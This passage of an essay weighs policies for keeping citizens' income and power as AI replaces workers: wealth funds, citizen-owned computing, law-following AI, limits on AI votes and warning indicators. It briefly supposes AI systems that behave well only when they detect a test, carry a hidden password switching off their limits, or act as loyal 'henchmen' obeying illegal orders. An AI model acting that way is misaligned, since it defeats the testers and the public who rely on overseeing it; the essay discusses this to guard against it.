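Even a tax that worked perfectly would leave people with little leverage, because the money would come from companies and pass through the government, and either could stop the payments.

### Funds and dividends

A public wealth fund would invest on the public's behalf and pay out the returns. The government could fill it with tax revenue, or require AI companies to issue shares to it. Building a large enough fund takes a long time. If the fund spent 3% of its value each year, in line with Norway's guideline, it would have to be worth nine times the example economy's annual output to pay the public 270. Faster growth would probably bring higher returns, but only on assets the fund already owned.

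Politicians can divert a dividend even when they can't spend the fund behind it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the dividend money, which cut each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 on a promise of full dividends, but in 2019 the legislature still paid much less than the formula required. Because Alaskans pay no state income tax, they had little besides their votes to withhold from the government.

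A constitution could protect the dividend as well as the principal. It would also have to specify who votes the fund's shares. If a fund owned 40% of every leading AI company and ministers controlled its votes, the fund would concentrate power, even though it was meant to spread income, because ministers would have a large say in who ran those companies.

### Shares and computing for every citizen

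The government could instead give the assets to citizens directly. Starting in 1992, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers while inflation was destroying their savings, and others lost them to fraudulent investment funds. Within a few years, managers and a small group of financiers controlled the largest firms.

A ban on selling the shares would keep the income widely spread, but it wouldn't give the holders control. Millions of small shareholders rarely vote together, and a company can issue shares that carry few votes, as Anthropic did. Citizens' dividends would depend on the company's directors instead of on a government minister.

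Control over the machines would give citizens more influence. In 2024, Sam Altman raised the possibility that people might one day receive a share of a future model's computing power instead of a basic income. They could use it, rent it out or, in principle, withdraw it. If citizens controlled 40% of the machines in the example economy and switched them off, output would fall by about 360. A strike by every worker would reduce output by only about 100 if, as in Restrepo's limit, human work merely adds to what the machines produce.

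That leverage would exist only if people could switch the machines off. Someone with a right to computing time in a company's data centre has only a claim against the operator, who could ignore a request to stop or sell the unused time to someone else. Cooperatives that owned their data centres and power supply would have much more control over them. The United States has a precedent in its roughly 900 electricity cooperatives, which serve about 42 million people. Most began in the 1930s and 1940s with federal loans, because private companies didn't think farms were worth connecting.

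Of the proposals about money, this one comes closest to replacing the leverage workers would lose. Its weakness is that a government with automated police could seize the data centres.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Human soldiers and officials can refuse to carry out a seizure like that. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a similar refusal into the AI systems that replace them. A law-following AI would serve the people it works for but refuse to break the law for them. The paper calls an AI that is loyal without this limit an "AI henchman".

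They argue that existing law wouldn't restrain such a system, because a machine doesn't fear prison or a lawsuit. In one example, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine. The prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably cover the damages. If the warden is an AI, the prisoner may have nobody to sue. The statute applies only to a "person", which excludes the AI, the state may be immune, and the medical staff did nothing wrong because the forged note deceived them.

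The main safeguard would be to test AI systems before the government could use them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that Congress could refuse to pay for government AI until officials proved that it followed the law. Courts could also cancel orders from systems that were not bound to follow the law, and government chips could be designed to run only certified systems.

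#### Who interprets the law?

The systems would need a way to decide what the law requires. A system that relied on its own reading of the law might reach a conclusion no judge would accept and act on it across the whole government. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the system predict how a court would rule. It would have to ignore improper influences on the result, such as bribing a judge or persuading the president to issue a pardon. But many rules that bind a government never come before a court, so the system would have no rulings on which to base a prediction.

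American presidents can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If government AI systems had to accept these interpretations, a president could authorise an illegal act by declaring it legal. If the systems could reject them, AI would be overruling an elected leader, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the constitution allows that. Judges would gain power too, because one ruling might change the behaviour of every government AI system at once. To reduce this risk, disputes could go first to a panel of judges chosen at random from across the country.

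An AI system that follows the law would enforce bad laws as reliably as good ones. In 1898 the US Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's rules against Black voters, so a system that acted on predicted court rulings would have turned those voters away. People sometimes refuse orders even when no court has ruled the orders illegal, as Romanian soldiers did in 1989 when they joined the demonstrators.

The opposite risk is that machines could start enforcing rules much more strictly than legislators intended, as participants warn in O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues' *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). People put up with many laws partly because nobody enforces them fully. The participants also ask whether a system should follow a law's literal text or its purpose. A government that builds such a system has to choose between them, although judges have argued about the question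 for generations.

#### Who checks the machines?

Understanding the law is probably the easier part for AI. According to the workshop report, an OpenAI model earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while a later one earned several A+ grades in 2025. Testing whether a system will obey the law is harder. The system might behave well only when it detects a test, or contain a hidden password that turns off its limits. If the president's own staff ran the tests, the public would be relying on the people the systems are supposed to restrain. Testers who answered to the legislature or the courts would be safer, provided they could inspect the systems in use, not just samples the government sent them.

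A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how a government may respond to AI that refuses some uses. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but the company wouldn't allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that this was illegal retaliation for the company's criticism, but said the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). In September an appeals court ruled 2–1 in a separate case that the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The majority cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into the model (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

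Anthropic was refusing uses that the Pentagon considered lawful, so this was not a direct test of law-following AI. But it does show how easily a government can get around an AI's refusal. It can buy another AI, which is easier than replacing thousands of soldiers who refuse. A law requiring the same limits of every supplier would remove that option, so legislation would protect the public better than any company's own rules.

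O'Keefe and colleagues are wary of an outright ban on AI in government because they expect AI to improve public services and think officials may need trusted AI to supervise less trustworthy systems. A narrower rule could reserve some posts for people, such as command of armed units. People in those posts would keep their ability to refuse orders only if the machines under them couldn't take orders from anyone else.

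### Should AI systems vote?

If AI systems came to have goals of their own, some people would want to give them the vote. Giving each system one vote would let whoever bought the most computing power win. If 150 million people voted and it cost $100 to run a copy of an AI system through an election, a company could match every human vote for $15 billion, about a sixtieth of what Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing. Politicians would then have to please the owners of data centres and could ignore almost everyone else.

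Goldstein and Salib consider capping AI's share of the vote and limiting copying, but these measures are meant for systems with goals of their own. The law could simply exclude any AI that does what a particular person wants, since its vote would only duplicate that person's. An official would have to distinguish the two kinds of system, and an owner who wanted extra votes would have an incentive to claim that an obedient system had goals of its own.

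Capping AI votes as a share of the total would limit the damage they could do but not remove it. If AI votes made up 20% of the total and all went the same way, their side would win with just over 37.5% of the human vote. With a cap of 5%, it would need about 47%, so the AI vote would matter only in fairly close elections. Without limits on copying, the owner with the most computing power could still dominate the AI vote.

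They also suggest requiring random variation in the political views of new copies. Someone who paid for a million more voters would then gain little, because roughly as many would oppose the buyer as agree. But the copies might still share an interest in cheap electricity or more data centres, whatever their other views.

Goldstein and Salib think all sides could accept such limits in advance, because a race to manufacture voters would be expensive and nobody could be sure of winning it. Agreeing once AIs can vote would be much harder, because they could help block the limits. The limits protect people's formal power, but officials or machines would still have to carry out the human majority's decisions.

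### Advisers, assemblies and warning signs

Another approach is to make citizens better at using the power they have. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates, much like the advisers Davidson proposes, that could keep up with AI-run institutions. People would keep some leverage over the companies providing these delegates if the law let them switch providers and take their records, as many countries let customers keep their phone number when they change carriers.

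Citizens' assemblies could help voters deal with subjects too complicated for an ordinary campaign. A government chooses perhaps a hundred people at random to hear from experts and debate a question over several weekends. Ireland's assembly recommended allowing abortion in 2017, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a binding referendum the next year. In France, the proposals of a climate assembly depended on President Emmanuel Macron keeping his promise to pass them on "without filter", and his government weakened or dropped many of them.

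An assembly on AI would need a similar route to a binding vote, and protection from persuasion, because a company can target a hundred people far more easily than a whole electorate. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more direct democracy would be enough, because it would make the state more vulnerable if AI reshaped the culture in which voters form their opinions.

Citizens also need to know when they are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each part of society:

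| Area | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of output, separate from labour and capital; the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes; AI spending that nobody supervises |
| Culture | How much widely consumed content people create; how many people have close relationships with AI, and how deep these are |
| Politics | How complex laws have become; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces; whether elections still change outcomes |

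Some of these would be easy to manipulate. If the law counted decisions made by AI, a company could pay someone to sign each one without reading it. It is also unclear where help from AI ends and loss of control begins, which Kulveit and colleagues list as a question for further research. The two percentages in the table of public income and state revenue would be a simpler start. Most rich countries already collect the data, and together the two figures show whether the burden is shifting.

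A measure could also trigger action automatically. Since 1970, American law has provided extra weeks of unemployment benefit when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. A legislature could similarly raise taxes on AI profits whenever the labour share fell below, say, 50%. But powerful groups may get the trigger switched off. The European Union had a rule against budget deficits above 3% of output, but when France and Germany broke it in 2003, other governments voted to suspend the proceedings against them. An automatic penalty mainly gives its targets a reason to fight it. Sending the money from any triggered tax straight to citizens would help, because the tax would then have millions of recipients to defend it, as an automatic benefit does.

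### What has to come first

| Proposal | Does it protect income? | Does it protect effective power? | When would it be too late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on AI | Yes, while the legislature keeps paying | Hardly | Once companies can ignore the tax office |
| Public fund and dividend | Yes, especially if the constitution protects the payments | Only if ministers don't control its shares | Once the most valuable assets cost too much to buy |
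| Shares for citizens | Yes, if people can't sell them | A little | The same |
| Computing that citizens run | Yes | Yes, while they can switch it off | Once a few firms hold nearly all the chips and power |
| Law-following AI | No | Yes, against illegal orders | Once machines that obey a leader have replaced soldiers and police |
| Limits on AI votes | No | Only if officials respect the result | Once AI systems can vote |
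| Delegates and assemblies | No | Somewhat, if their decisions bind | Once leaders can ignore a referendum |
| Measures with triggers | Indirectly | Indirectly | Once the losses have already happened |

Proposals that protect income will probably become more popular as wages disappear, because more voters will need the money. Proposals that protect effective power lack this advantage, because a voter notices a missing payment at once but may never find out that the police have machines that would obey an illegal order. Yet the payments depend on protecting effective power, because somebody has to collect the money from companies that would rather keep it.

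Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes and limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value such measures sacrifice, the harder companies and countries will try to evade them. A rule requiring police machines to obey the law should sacrifice little value. Its main drawback would be delay, since a government that must test each system before using it will adopt AI more slowly than one that doesn't. Generals may object to the delay if a rival's army isn't waiting. They would have a weaker case for exempting machines that police the country's own citizens, so a legislature could start with those.
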